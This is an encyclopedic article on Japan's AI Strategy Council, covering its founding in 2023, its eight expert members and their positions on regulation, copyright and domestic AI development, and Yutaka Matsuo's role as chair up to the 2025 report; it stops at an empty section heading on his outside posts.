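# The Members of Japan's AI Strategy Council and Yutaka Matsuo's Chairmanship

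## The eight experts appointed in May 2023

Japan's AI Strategy Council (*AI Senryaku Kaigi*) was a panel of eight outside experts that advised the Japanese government on artificial intelligence. English-language documents also call it the AI Strategic Council or the AI strategy conference. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government set it up in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council and later led the larger panels that followed it. Ministers attended its meetings, and a group of ministry officials, the AI Strategy Team, prepared its discussions and incorporated the results into policy.

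### Founding and standing

Kishida announced the council on 9 May 2023, at a meeting in the prime minister's office with six people in their thirties and forties from the AI business. According to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023), a news agency report from that evening, Kishida said that a big question was whether the government could keep up with the field. Use of ChatGPT was growing quickly, and so were worries about privacy, copyright and false information. The council first met on the morning of 11 May, for forty minutes. Its task, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023), was to consider both the promotion of AI and the rules for it.

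The government launched the council by reorganising an older body, the AI Strategy Implementation Council, according to *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a news article translated by the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist and former president of Keio University, had chaired the earlier body, according to a profile from the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research (2020). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, a one-page chart of the new arrangements, lists only two names beneath Anzai's for that body: Hiroaki Kitano, then president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, and Atsushi Shinjo, a professor at Keio.

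Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the government's "AI Strategy 2019". CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, credits Anzai's group, while the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a draft policy paper by the ruling party's project team on AI, credits the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of cabinet ministers under the chief cabinet secretary. Both can be right, since Anzai's profile places his group under the council. The experts probably did the groundwork for a strategy that the ministers adopted.

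No founding order, legal basis or written terms of reference for the 2023 council has been found, so the best evidence of its standing is what Kishida told its first meeting. According to the Cabinet Office's summary minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he called the council a meeting of experts and said its work would go into the government's annual innovation strategy, its annual economic and fiscal guidelines, and international rule-making, in which Japan had a leading role that year as G7 president. His remarks did not oblige any ministry to follow the council's advice.

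Kishida also described the AI Strategy Team as a body under the council, although the team was older. The Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) dates the team's first meeting to 24 April, seventeen days before the experts met. The officials spent 25 minutes discussing the precautions that ChatGPT users should take, how ministries could use such tools, and preparations for the G7. Hideki Murai, an aide to the prime minister, led the team. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩ戦略チーム 構成員名簿* lists fourteen other officials as members, from the digital, communications, foreign, education and economy ministries and from the offices for science policy, cybersecurity, intellectual property and personal data.

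Murai moderated the council's first meeting as well. Matsuo opened it by explaining that the day's list of issues would set the scope of later discussion. Murai then went through the list, and the members responded in turn. So the government framed the questions that the experts answered, at least at the start. The ministers present included Sanae Takaichi, then responsible for science and technology policy and later prime minister. The digital and education ministers sent deputies. Ministers submitted written statements, which left most of the forty minutes to the members.

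The council's first product, a paper on generative AI that its members agreed on 26 May 2023, again came from both official preparation and expert discussion. The Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) shows that the paper was on the agenda of the officials' own meeting on 22 May. Four days later the council discussed a draft with ministers for an hour, and the members then continued alone for two more. All eight members except Kitano and Yohei Sadoshima had brought papers of their own, according to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). The English summary, under the name AI Strategic Council, presents the result as the members' work "as experts" rather than as a government decision.

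### The members

The Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, the official roster for the first meeting, gives one post for each member.

| Member | Post in May 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, Institute for Future Initiatives, University of Tokyo | AI ethics |
| Atsushi Okada | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Law |
| Yoshihiro Kawahara | Professor, Graduate School of Engineering, University of Tokyo | Computing research |
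| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief executive, Sony Research | Industrial research |
| Yohei Sadoshima | President, Cork | Publishing |
| Kunihiro Tanaka | President, Sakura Internet | Cloud computing |
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | Professor, Graduate School of Engineering, University of Tokyo | AI research |
| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Associate professor, Center for Global Communications, International University of Japan | Disinformation research |

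Four of the eight were academics, three headed companies and one practised law. Three of the four academics, Ema, Kawahara and Matsuo, worked at the University of Tokyo, the last two in the same graduate school. Anzai's group had leaned towards Keio. It had included no practising lawyer, publisher or head of a cloud company, so the new council was broader in occupation.

The minutes of the first meeting omit the speakers' names, but they show that members spoke in turn. The subjects follow the order of the roster, and the last remarks read like a chair's summing-up. Matching remarks to members this way is an inference, but a fairly safe one, and it gives an idea of what each member contributed.

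Ema's subject was the place of AI in society. The remarks in Ema's turn were that competitors should cooperate on responsible development and that the general public should take part in deciding which values matter. Ema also worked on these questions for the communications ministry, as a member of its study group on AI governance in 2024. By then Ema had moved to Tokyo College, another institute of the same university.

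Before joining the council, Okada did policy work for the ruling party, whose white paper lists Okada in a working group of five, four of them lawyers, that helped to sort the issues and write the text. The white paper recommended that the government consider measures, including legislation, against three dangers: serious violations of human rights, threats to national security and improper interference in democracy. The legal remarks at the council's first meeting mention the same three, which supports attributing them to Okada and suggests how ideas passed from the party to the council. Okada's firm, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, dated the appointment to 11 May, the day of that meeting, in *Atsushi Okada becomes a member of the AI Strategy Council, Cabinet Office* (2023). The following January, Okada took an advisory role with the AI Governance Association, according to the firm's *Atsushi Okada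 becomes a member of the Council of Experts* (2024).

Kawahara was the second engineering professor after Matsuo. In the third set of remarks, the speaker argued that Japan should build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and have at least one on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The speaker was concerned with regulation as much as research, because people who had only observed such a system from outside might write safety rules that held back useful work.

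Kitano was the only one of the eight who had also served in Anzai's group. Between the two appointments, Kitano had gone from president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories to head of Sony Research, and so spoke for research inside a large company. In March 2023 Kitano told the ruling party's team that the change under way was comparable to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. In the fourth set of remarks at the council, a speaker who was attending an AI conference in San Francisco that day made the same comparison.

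Sadoshima, whose company Cork represents manga artists and novelists, was the only member from the creative industries, at a time when the use of copyrighted works to train AI was among the main public worries. Sadoshima's remarks were short and undecided. AI was cutting creators' working hours, Sadoshima said, but it might equally let creators in other countries overtake the Japanese.

Tanaka ran Sakura Internet, which operates data centres and sells cloud computing. The sixth speaker, who mentioned having listed a company on the stock market eighteen years earlier, wanted Japan to build its own digital industry and warned of a trade deficit of nearly 10 trillion yen in cloud services alone by 2030. Tanaka had both knowledge of the subject and a business interest in it. In a written statement to the same meeting, the economy minister promised to expand computing capacity for AI, partly by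 supporting private companies.

Yamaguchi studied disinformation at the International University of Japan's Center for Global Communications, a research institute on the information society. Speaking in turn, Yamaguchi cited AI-generated pictures of flooding that a user had spread during a disaster in Shizuoka prefecture the year before. Yamaguchi proposed tools that would let anyone check whether an image was likely to be AI-generated, and better public education about AI.

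### How the government chose them

No published selection criteria have been found. The closest thing to a stated reason is in Prime Minister Kishida's closing remarks on 11 May, when he thanked the members for their knowledge of AI research, business, law and ethics. Those fields describe the group fairly well, but they do not explain why the government chose these eight people over the many others who would have fitted.

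The ruling party set up a project team under the lawmaker Masaaki Taira on 3 February 2023, and the team held seven hearings before the end of March. In its draft paper, the team pointed out that the government had no plan for an "AI Strategy 2023". It asked for a new national strategy, a single command post for AI policy and more use of outside experts. Kishida announced the council within six weeks of the draft.

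Three of the eight had already helped the party. Okada was in the working group, Matsuo had spoken at the hearing on 17 February, and Kitano had spoken at the one on 14 March. The team quoted both speakers on the opening page of its paper, and the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the summary of the final paper, kept both quotations. Matsuo's was the more alarming and, in the English version (Liberal Democratic Party, 2023), includes the phrase "a high possibility that almost all white-collar jobs could be affected."

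This should not be overstated, since only two of the nine named outside speakers at the hearings joined the council. Those left out included Toru Nishikawa of the AI company Preferred Networks, who spoke at the same hearing as Kitano, and Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology. The government also did not simply recruit the six guests Kishida met on 9 May. Jiji named two of them, the AI entrepreneur Daisuke Okanohara and Fumiko Kudo of an organisation affiliated with the World Economic Forum, and neither was on the roster two days later. Officials had probably settled most of the names before the announcement, because the first meeting followed so soon after it. The party's hearings show that Matsuo, Kitano and Okada were familiar to the politicians working on AI, but no comparable evidence has surfaced for the other five.

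### Who was absent

None of the eight experts represented a consumer organisation or a trade union, although Matsuo had told the ruling party that AI would probably affect nearly all office work. None specialised in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Ema and Yamaguchi worked on the social risks of AI, but as academics rather than as representatives of consumers or workers.

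The government could have appointed a wider range of people, as it did on another AI panel. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2024) lists 36 members and three advisers on the ministry's AI Network Society council in December 2024. They included Tamayo Kimura of the Housewives' Federation, a national consumer organisation; Koichi Takahashi, a scientist at the research institute RIKEN who headed the AI Alignment Network; and Noriko Kondo, who ran a group concerned with older people and technology. The ministry's undated earlier roster, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, lists 40 members, including a second consumer representative, Miki Osada, from a network of telecommunications users. Business was also well represented, with people from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Fujitsu. Despite the council's size, neither roster included a trade union.

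The comparison has limits, because the two councils did different jobs. A forty-minute meeting with the prime minister was long enough for eight people to each speak, but not for 36. The councils also had people in common. Matsuo belonged to both, and Anzai was one of the ministry council's three advisers. Ema sat with Kimura and Takahashi on the ministry council's governance study group, so consumer and alignment specialists had at least an indirect way to reach two of the eight, though they were not members of the council Kishida had asked for advice.

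The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) shows that by November 2025 Kimura and Takahashi were no longer on the ministry council's main list of members either, while Kondo and Matsuo remained.

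## What the members argued about promoting AI and limiting its risks, 2023–2024

The council's minutes omit speakers' names, so the papers members wrote are the best evidence of what each one argued. Several date from the second meeting, on 26 May 2023, and they suggest that members spoke in roster order. The remarks in the Cabinet Office's minutes of that meeting begin with points from Ema's paper, then cover seven considerations on regulation that Okada's paper also lists. Later remarks cover the trade deficit, which was Tanaka's subject, and disinformation, which was Yamaguchi's.

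This pattern had ended by the meeting on 22 May 2024. The minutes, the AI Strategy Council's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), begin the members' remarks with creative work, although Sadoshima, the only publisher, was well down the roster. The order of speaking therefore cannot be used to identify who made a remark at the later meetings, and other evidence is needed.

### Regulation and disinformation

Okada's main point was that the government should stop treating regulation as a choice between hard law (binding legislation) and soft law (non-binding guidance and standards). In a three-page paper on legal questions, Okada argued that the government should not rule out legislation, because well-designed laws can protect individuals and make business more predictable. But legislation dates quickly in a fast-changing field and can hold back innovation, so guidance matters too. Okada wanted officials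 to first identify the problems specific to AI and check whether existing law covered them. If it did not, they would have to decide, among other things, which AI counted as high-risk, how duties should differ between developers, providers and users, and how Japan could enforce its rules against foreign companies.

In the same paper, Okada called for faster procedures for relaxing old rules, so that companies would not be afraid to try new businesses. Privacy law was a possible example of rules that were both too strict and incomplete. Its uniform requirement for consent before a company passes on personal data might be too rigid, while inaccurate statements about people in AI output might need new measures.

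Yamaguchi was warier of legislation. In slides for the same meeting, Yamaguchi warned against starting with strong measures such as bans, arguing that they would discourage good uses without stopping bad ones and would push the problems out of sight. Yamaguchi preferred minimal regulation, the strictest possible use of existing law, and a standing body that could meet quickly when a new risk appeared. Yamaguchi also thought special rules during elections and disasters were worth considering, but with care.

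Of AI's risks, disinformation worried Yamaguchi most. That week a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had briefly pushed down share prices, and a major Indian television channel had reported it as real. Yamaguchi thought that public education was becoming insufficient to deal with such fakes. The slides therefore called for online platforms to label content, in addition to the detection tools already proposed on 11 May.

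Okada doubted that requiring labels on AI-generated material would work. Because such material is hard to spot, Okada wrote, the requirement might lead people to hide it, and human and AI work might become so mixed that nobody could trace which was which. Yamaguchi proposed that platforms do the labeling rather than the people posting the material, which partly avoids the first problem. But the proposal depended on technology that Yamaguchi said researchers still needed to develop.

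Ema approached regulation through Japan's existing guidelines. Ema's paper pointed out that principles for older kinds of AI, which recognise or predict things, stressed fairness, privacy and human oversight, and that generative and conversational systems raised further questions about human dignity, emotional manipulation and dependence on machines. A matching remark in the minutes suggested updating the guidelines to cover these questions. Ema also wanted guides to help organisations assess their own risks, and arrangements for responding to incidents and providing remedies. The call on 11 May to involve the public does not appear in the paper, so it is attributed to Ema only from the speaking order.

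### Building AI in Japan

The speaker in Kawahara's turn on 11 May wanted a Japanese model on the scale of GPT-3, partly to improve safety rules and partly because, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, researchers believed that new abilities emerge at about that size. Japan had not yet reached that scale. A chart in the Cabinet Office's issues paper for the meeting listed a model from the Japanese company ABEJA at 13 billion parameters and a Japanese-language version of HyperCLOVA at 82 billion. The speaker doubted that a traditional, centrally planned state project was the best way to catch up, because nobody could predict how the technology would develop even in the short term.

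On 26 May the corresponding speaker described building a model as a starting point and said researchers in other fields should eventually use AI as routinely as they use mathematics and computers. The speaker had interviewed researchers about the future. Slides that Kawahara prepared for an education ministry panel a year later contain a forecast of this kind, made in 2023 with advice from many people. It included Nobel-level discoveries as well as copyright infringement, electricity shortages and the use of AI for propaganda. Kawahara thought companies should develop the business opportunities of the next year or two, and universities and national institutes should do the science.

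On 22 May 2024 a speaker, almost certainly Kawahara again, told the council that work had already begun on developments the forecast had placed five to ten years away. The speaker thought the government was now neglecting people. Japan was attracting chip factories, but it had no industry that designed and sold AI chips, and it was losing the engineers who could do so.

In a paper of 26 May, Tanaka argued that Japan should develop and use its own AI because growing use of foreign systems such as ChatGPT would widen the trade deficit, as the move to cloud computing was already doing. A speaker whose remarks match the paper added that models trained mainly on English data would serve Japan less well. The speaker also said that large internet companies paid for computing capacity in the United States, but that Japan had few IT companies of that size.

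The figures behind this argument varied. One speaker put the current deficit in information services at 4.7 trillion yen on 11 May, and on 26 May a speaker put it at about 3 trillion. The "digital deficit" did rise, however, from 5.4 trillion yen in 2023, according to the economy ministry, to 6.7 trillion in 2024, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. But only 2.5 trillion of the 2024 figure came from computer services. Another 2.5 trillion came from consulting and 1.7 trillion from copyright royalties, and domestic data centres would do little to reduce either. The argument also left out the cost of the imported chips that those data centres need.

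### Business interests

Tanaka was open about the fact that his company stood to gain from these proposals. The paper introduced Sakura Internet and its data centre in Hokkaido, and listed his posts as head of the Software Association and the Japan Data Center Association. The AI Strategy Council's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of the meeting on 7 November 2023, records that a later speaker, probably Tanaka, praised the economy ministry's "GPU diplomacy", meaning its efforts to obtain the scarce chips used to train AI, and asked the government to continue them.

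In March 2026 the government formally adopted Sakura Internet's service for Government Cloud, the programme that provides public bodies with cloud computing. Sakura Internet was the first domestic provider to qualify, and it described the decision to a communications ministry working group that May.

This does not show that Tanaka's seat on the council helped the company. The decision came almost three years after the paper, and the economy ministry had its own reasons for wanting domestic suppliers. By September 2024 its officials were warning, much as Tanaka had, that relying entirely on foreign AI would widen the digital deficit. But the council's procedure was weak. The minutes of the four meetings, held twice in May 2023 and once each in November 2023 and May 2024, mention no formal declaration of interests and no member stepping aside when the discussion turned to computing.

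Another such connection came up on 22 May 2024, when one speaker told the council about Innovation Nippon, a research project run with Google Japan, and recommended its new report on generative AI in Japan. The speaker cited the report to argue that small companies and less educated people were falling behind in using AI, although the tools were cheap and easy to use.

Another member at that meeting warned more generally that as policy became more specific, the government would need more expertise of its own to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The member said officials should still use companies' knowledge but also bring specialists into public bodies, including the AI Safety Institute that Japan had set up that February. The warning was relevant to the council itself, which relied partly on company heads for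 expertise.

### Creators and copyright

Copyright divided the members less than might be expected. On 26 May 2023, the speaker in Sadoshima's turn called the existing law well balanced because it supported AI development and protected creators. The speaker worried that artists who published online without the support of a company's legal department might misunderstand the law and groundlessly accuse others of infringement. The speaker also worried that Japanese companies might hesitate to train AI on Japanese works, out of consideration for creators, and leave foreign companies to exploit them first.

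In November one speaker, very probably Sadoshima, gave a concrete example of this second worry. Chinese companies had asked the speaker to make and publish manga with their AI, and the speaker said that even someone who could not draw at all could now produce reasonable manga with it. The speaker warned that if Japan protected its creators too strictly, Japanese people might end up making manga with Chinese tools, but admitted to having no solution.

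Okada also thought the law was sound in principle but was less sure that it was working. Japan's permissive rules on training data had given the country a reputation as a "machine learning paradise", yet its AI industry lagged behind. Okada asked whether the law was mainly helping foreign AI companies at the expense of Japan's publishers and artists. One possible response was a scheme to pay rights holders, although Okada noted that existing compensation schemes had their own problems.

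In May 2024, one speaker said that creators were still very anxious, and wanted the government to explain how AI could spread while their rights stayed protected. The speaker was concerned partly because what creators said reached a wide audience. Another speaker complained that some people thought anything an AI produced was acceptable, even when it closely resembled an existing work. The proposed remedy was better public information. No speaker is recorded as calling for tighter limits on training itself, though a council with more creators might have discussed them.

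### The tentative summary of issues

The members used their two-hour private session on 26 May 2023 to revise their first joint paper, the tentative summary of issues, in both a full and a shorter version. It is hard to tell how much they changed, but someone was still adding material after officials discussed the paper at their own meeting on 22 May. The full text mentions the fake Pentagon picture, which Yamaguchi's slides date to 23 May.

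Risk has by far the most space, more than four pages, compared with less than two each for the use of AI and its development. The members gave two reasons for putting it first. People already in difficulty because of AI needed help, and companies would develop and offer AI more freely once they knew where the "guardrails" were. The paper lists seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
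- easier and more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- misuse in education, such as homework written by AI
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

For most of these risks, the members recommended using existing law first and considering further measures only where it fell short. On copyright, for example, they said the government should explain the current law carefully and then work with experts on the difficult cases. On unemployment, they asked for little more than research and retraining. They also asked developers to disclose more about their data and methods, and suggested that the government approach the main developers directly.

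Several members' arguments are recognisable in the text. It warns, as Okada had, against reducing regulation to a choice between hard and soft law. It describes disinformation as having been "democratised", a word that Yamaguchi's slides also use. Its section on the risks of not using AI includes a growing digital deficit, possible interruption of foreign services, and difficulty understanding technical dangers without taking part in development. The last is close to the argument made in Kawahara's turn to speak. Since the members had been discussing the draft with officials for two weeks, the similarities do not prove who wrote which passage.

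Ema had less success. The seven risks do not include emotional manipulation or dependence on machines, and the text does not mention remedies for people harmed by AI, though it ends with a call for the government to listen widely to the public and to businesses. The list also omits the possibility that advanced AI might escape human control. The closest reference is a line in the annex about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

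The members wanted government offices to set an example by trying generative AI, and people of all ages to learn to use it well. Their priorities for AI development were computing capacity and data. They wrote that the supply of computing capacity fell far short of demand and that the government should provide sufficient support. But they wanted companies to lead, so that official procedures would not slow them down, and they expected anyone who received public support to accept greater responsibility for transparency.

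### Towards rules for high-risk AI

In November 2023 the members discussed how to make companies follow guidelines on AI. One speaker liked the idea of outside audits but doubted how much they could show, because bias is hard to audit and a system that keeps learning may change after the audit. A certificate might mislead people into thinking a model was safe in every respect. Another speaker pointed out that companies were connecting AI services to one another and passing on the results, so a firm could become a provider without realising it. This complicated the tentative summary's plan to sort duties by developer, provider and user. A third speaker wanted to be able to trace who had made a piece of AI content and how.

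Only one member mentioned legislation that day, briefly saying that it might be necessary for transparency. It soon became a firmer possibility. A list of future issues in the chair's name, for the seventh meeting, included formal rules among the ways to make companies follow the guidelines. In February 2024, Okada and four colleagues produced a draft on legal governance for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team. The draft described how Europe, the United States and China were moving towards legal rules for the most advanced models. In April, the party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) recommended soft law together with the minimum necessary hard law.

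On 22 May 2024, a day after the European Union adopted its AI Act, the council considered a paper with a similar approach, credited to the AI Strategy Team of officials. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, officials would consider whether to supplement soft law with legislation for developers of high-risk AI with a large impact. Existing industry laws would generally cover companies that provided or used such AI. The government would also look at ways to correct or remove AI that people were likely to misuse.

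The members who spoke supported considering legal rules for high-risk AI, but did not commit to passing them. Several said outright that they agreed, and the minutes record no objection. One speaker expected criticism because people were arguing about regulation without agreeing on what "high-risk" meant or what the rules would be. Another wanted the government to give companies a reason to follow soft law by explaining what they would gain from it. The discussion continued in other bodies and led to the AI Promotion Act of 2025.

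### Time and attendance

The meetings of 11 May 2023, 7 November 2023 and 22 May 2024 each lasted forty minutes. Kitano is not on the attendance list for either of the last two, and had joined only the private session on 26 May 2023. With seven members present, each would have had less than six minutes even if nobody else spoke. On 22 May 2024 the time also had to cover two ministers' greetings, four presentations, two rounds of comments and closing remarks from Murai. The members had enough time to comment on a policy but hardly enough to work one out, which may partly explain why they disagreed so little. In April 2024 the council had approved the government's AI guidelines for business in writing, without meeting.

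The members probably had more influence outside these meetings. According to its text, the tentative summary of issues came out of intensive discussions between members and the AI Strategy Team. In November 2023 Murai said the summary had been the starting point for the business guidelines, the support for AI development and Japan's work on AI in the G7, though he had good reason to praise people who had volunteered for the government's programme. In May 2024 he told the members that each of them was a parent of the AI strategy, and asked them to publicise its successes in the media to widen public support.

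## Yutaka Matsuo as chair: powers, views and outside posts

Matsuo has spent most of his academic career at the University of Tokyo. He graduated there in 1997 and received a doctorate in engineering in 2002, according to *Yutaka Matsuo*, a profile on his university laboratory's website. After posts at a national research institute and at Stanford, he returned as an associate professor in 2007 and became a professor in 2019. His fields are web mining, which means finding patterns in web data, and deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that today's chatbots depend on.

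He also teaches on a large scale and supports start-ups. In slides for the Foreign Press Center Japan in May 2024, Matsuo reported that enrolment in his laboratory's courses had risen from about 5,700 to nearly 12,500 in a year, and that the laboratory had produced 23 start-ups. He emphasised both training and start-ups in his advice as chair.

### What the chair did

At the council's first two meetings, Matsuo introduced the discussion before Murai explained the officials' papers. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Matsuo on 26 May 2023 described the tentative summary of issues as a draft built on the members' opinions and concerns. Because officials were so closely involved, it is hard to say how much of the early agenda came from Matsuo.

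Matsuo's role is better documented from August 2024, when the council began meeting jointly with the AI Institutional Study Group, which it had set up to consider legislation. He chaired both, and the minutes of the joint meetings attribute his remarks to him by name but keep the other members anonymous.

Matsuo collected the council members' views before the first joint meeting, on 2 August, and summarised them himself, which left most of the time to the study group. One view was that Japan should start with small legal measures if necessary, so that it would not be too late to deal with a future emergency. But Prime Minister Kishida laid down the principles for the group's work, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). He wanted to combine safety with innovation, keep the rules flexible and compatible with international ones, and have the government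 itself buy and use AI properly.

On 26 December the two bodies met for half an hour at the prime minister's office to consider a draft interim report. Matsuo asked the members to approve it and let him handle any minor changes before the public consultation. Nobody objected. He then summarised the report for Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, and asked the government to promptly consider a bill. Ishiba told ministers to prepare one along the lines Matsuo had explained, as the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records.

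The chair's role was important because Matsuo put the experts' conclusions to the prime minister, but this does not make him the author of the policy. His summary repeated all four of Kishida's principles, and he thanked the officials for putting the report together. Officials also handled the public consultation, which drew 4,557 comments. At the meeting of 4 February 2025, they presented the resulting changes and said that the substance was the same. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that Matsuo again obtained the members' agreement and said he would send the report up to the ministers on the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council.

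### Formal powers

Unlike the council, the study group has a known founding document, a single page with six clauses. The published text is a draft that leaves the day in July 2024 blank, but it is reliable because the council adopted it unchanged on 19 July, according to the Cabinet Office's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). The members did so by circulating the papers rather than meeting.

The document gave Matsuo considerable control over what the public could learn about the group's discussions. Meetings were closed in principle. The chair had to publish the content of the discussions, in minutes or another suitable form, but could withhold all or part of it if he judged publication inappropriate. The rules did not define "inappropriate" or require him to give reasons. The chair also decided any other question about how the group ran.

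The document listed the members in an annex, so the chair did not appoint them under these rules. The Cabinet Office acted as the secretariat. The document had no clause on voting.

In practice, the group published minutes. The minutes of its fourth meeting, on 12 September 2024, list the members present and the outside witnesses, who included a representative of Google's Asia-Pacific policy staff. Matsuo is not known to have withheld a record, although outsiders would find it hard to tell if part of one had been left out.

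### Regulation and severe risks

Matsuo favours light regulation but does not oppose legislation. At a round table on 4 April 2024, which the magazine Japan Spotlight published as *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* (2024), he said that the European Union had chosen strong regulation, the United States had chosen innovation, and Japan and Britain were striking a balance between the two. He thought governments were using AI policy partly for political display and should ask what would really help the economy, and he advised carrying on as before.

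By December Matsuo was presenting a plan for legislation. He told Ishiba that Japan should avoid excessive rules that obstructed innovation but take indispensable measures, including official guidelines based on international principles, investigations of malicious cases, and government monitoring of the main AI companies. Much of this was the group's agreed position, but his closing remarks were more personal. He said he had been struck by how far the plan went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law, and suggested that it might be the most advanced system in the world. Okada had argued against that choice at the council since 2023.

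Matsuo was more worried about the caution of Japanese companies. At the round table he said that staff often stopped a project because nobody wanted to take responsibility for a remote legal risk. One example was a company training AI on a cloud server in Singapore. Lawyers could not rule out that Singapore's copyright law applied, so the manager hesitated, even though the real danger was close to nil. Another example was uncertainty over whether a language model counts as personal information if its training material might still have contained some personal data. Matsuo wanted the government to create precedents, backed by legal opinions, that other organisations could follow. This would speed up adoption, but a mistake in the first opinion would affect everyone who relied on it.

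He gave severe risks much less attention. When the moderator asked about the "technological singularity", the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence, Matsuo replied that starting there would make the discussion too diffuse and that industrial uses should come first. The risks he then named were unclear training data and dangerous or discriminatory output, which he treated as research problems. At the council on 26 May 2023, the last speaker, probably Matsuo, had asked for arrangements to deal with unknown risks as well as known crimes, but had not described any.

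This is a little surprising, since Matsuo expected several more major breakthroughs and did not think researchers fully understood the technology. According to the Boston Global Forum's *Advanced AI Technologies for Government 24/7* (2025), he said in an April 2025 talk that the inner workings of large neural networks were still partly mysterious, though research was gradually explaining them. The rest of the talk, in the forum's summary, was mainly about robots.

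His proposals for defence show the same priorities. In a paper on generative AI in industry for the council's meeting of 22 May 2024, Matsuo suggested using language models to propose defensive operations and image analysis to predict intrusions by foreign ships and aircraft. He urged caution about involving Japanese research institutions, but did not discuss what would happen if the systems were wrong.

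### Developing AI in Japan and the "20 to 80" estimate

In arguing for domestic AI, Matsuo said at the round table that Japan was completely behind in digital technology and that most of the products people there used every day, such as Zoom and Word, were foreign. However, he thought the country was competing well in generative AI. It was adding computing capacity and had a fair number of developers, even if it could not match the resources of its foreign rivals.

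He often described this position in terms of shogi (Japanese chess). In the Japanese version of the round table, Matsuo compared Japan to a player who is losing but whose evaluation score is slowly improving, a sentence the English version omits. He explained that such a player has no obvious path to victory and can only keep making the best available moves and wait for a chance. For Japan, he said, a change of government in the United States might provide that chance.

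According to the AI Strategy Council's minutes for 22 May 2024, Murai reported that Matsuo had at first put Japan's position at "20 to 80" and now put it at "30 to 70". The comparison probably explains these numbers, because broadcasts of shogi matches commonly show a computer's estimate of each player's chance of winning in this form. Matsuo seems to have meant that Japan was still clearly losing, but less badly than before.

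The numbers were an expert's impression rather than a measurement. Matsuo's paper for the meeting contains neither the numbers nor a method for calculating them. Seven weeks earlier he had said only that the gap was not growing much, and that he would not go so far as to call it narrower. Murai himself immediately added that Japan's ability to develop AI was still insufficient, and pointed out that OpenAI had announced its video generator Sora in February and the fast voice model GPT-4o in May. Yet he included the improvement from 20 to 30 among the successes he asked the members to publicise.

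Matsuo was also partly judging his own work. His paper credited the council with a central role in the year's policies, and he praised the government's "best moves" at the round table, to the foreign press, and in front of both Kishida and Ishiba. There was some evidence of progress. In August 2024 he told Kishida that some Japanese models now surpassed American products in Japanese. But in his slides for the press that May, he had noted that many domestic models had at most tens of billions of parameters.

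A paper from Matsuo's laboratory for the Council for Achieving New Capitalism, a government panel on economic policy, warned that Japan was building chip factories without a strategy for finding them customers. In his May 2024 paper, Matsuo proposed that Japan study AI applications first and then design chips for them. He also proposed locating data centres near power stations and training models on surplus renewable electricity, because operators can pause training and resume it later without losing much work.

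### Adoption by industry

Matsuo already wanted Japan to use generative AI widely before he chaired the AI Strategy Council. In *第17回『新しい資本主義実現会議』提出資料* (2023), a paper for the New Capitalism council dated sixteen days before the AI Strategy Council first met, he cited an estimate that the technology would affect 80 per cent of American workers and argued that it could greatly raise productivity. A year later he added that an ageing country had less reason than others to fear unemployment and had to act soon.

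In the May 2024 paper, Matsuo tried to estimate how much Japan could gain by multiplying each country's GDP by the share of its companies that had not yet begun to reorganise their work around digital technology. That share was 52 per cent in Japan and 21 per cent in the United States. On this measure, Japan's room for improvement was 37 per cent of America's, although its economy was less than a sixth of the size. The calculation counts slow adoption as potential for growth, which is reasonable only if the companies that have fallen behind can catch up.

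His suggestions for particular industries were mostly about connecting data. Language models are good at converting data between formats, so hospitals could use them to combine patient records from incompatible systems, and manufacturers could use them to link sales information with product design. For robotics, Matsuo proposed a shared platform where companies and researchers would pool records of robots' movements and sensor readings. More data would produce better models, which would attract more developers and so more data. He joined the board of the AI Robot Association the same year, and in his April 2025 talk presented it as the organisation that would build such a platform.

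Matsuo suggested that Japan join Singapore's two-year, S$70 million project to develop a language model for Southeast Asia. Japan would contribute developers and computing capacity, and the model would learn Japanese as well as the region's languages, which could open the market there to Japanese companies.

Matsuo thought all this depended on training. He wrote that only a few per cent of Japan's retraining subsidies went to digital skills and AI, and that people did not know what to study next. About 300,000 people a year took the government's basic IT examination, and he thought the number should be at least ten times higher. He also wanted students around the country to start small companies that would help local businesses use AI, much as neighbourhood electrical shops once helped customers with the appliances they sold.

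### Outside posts

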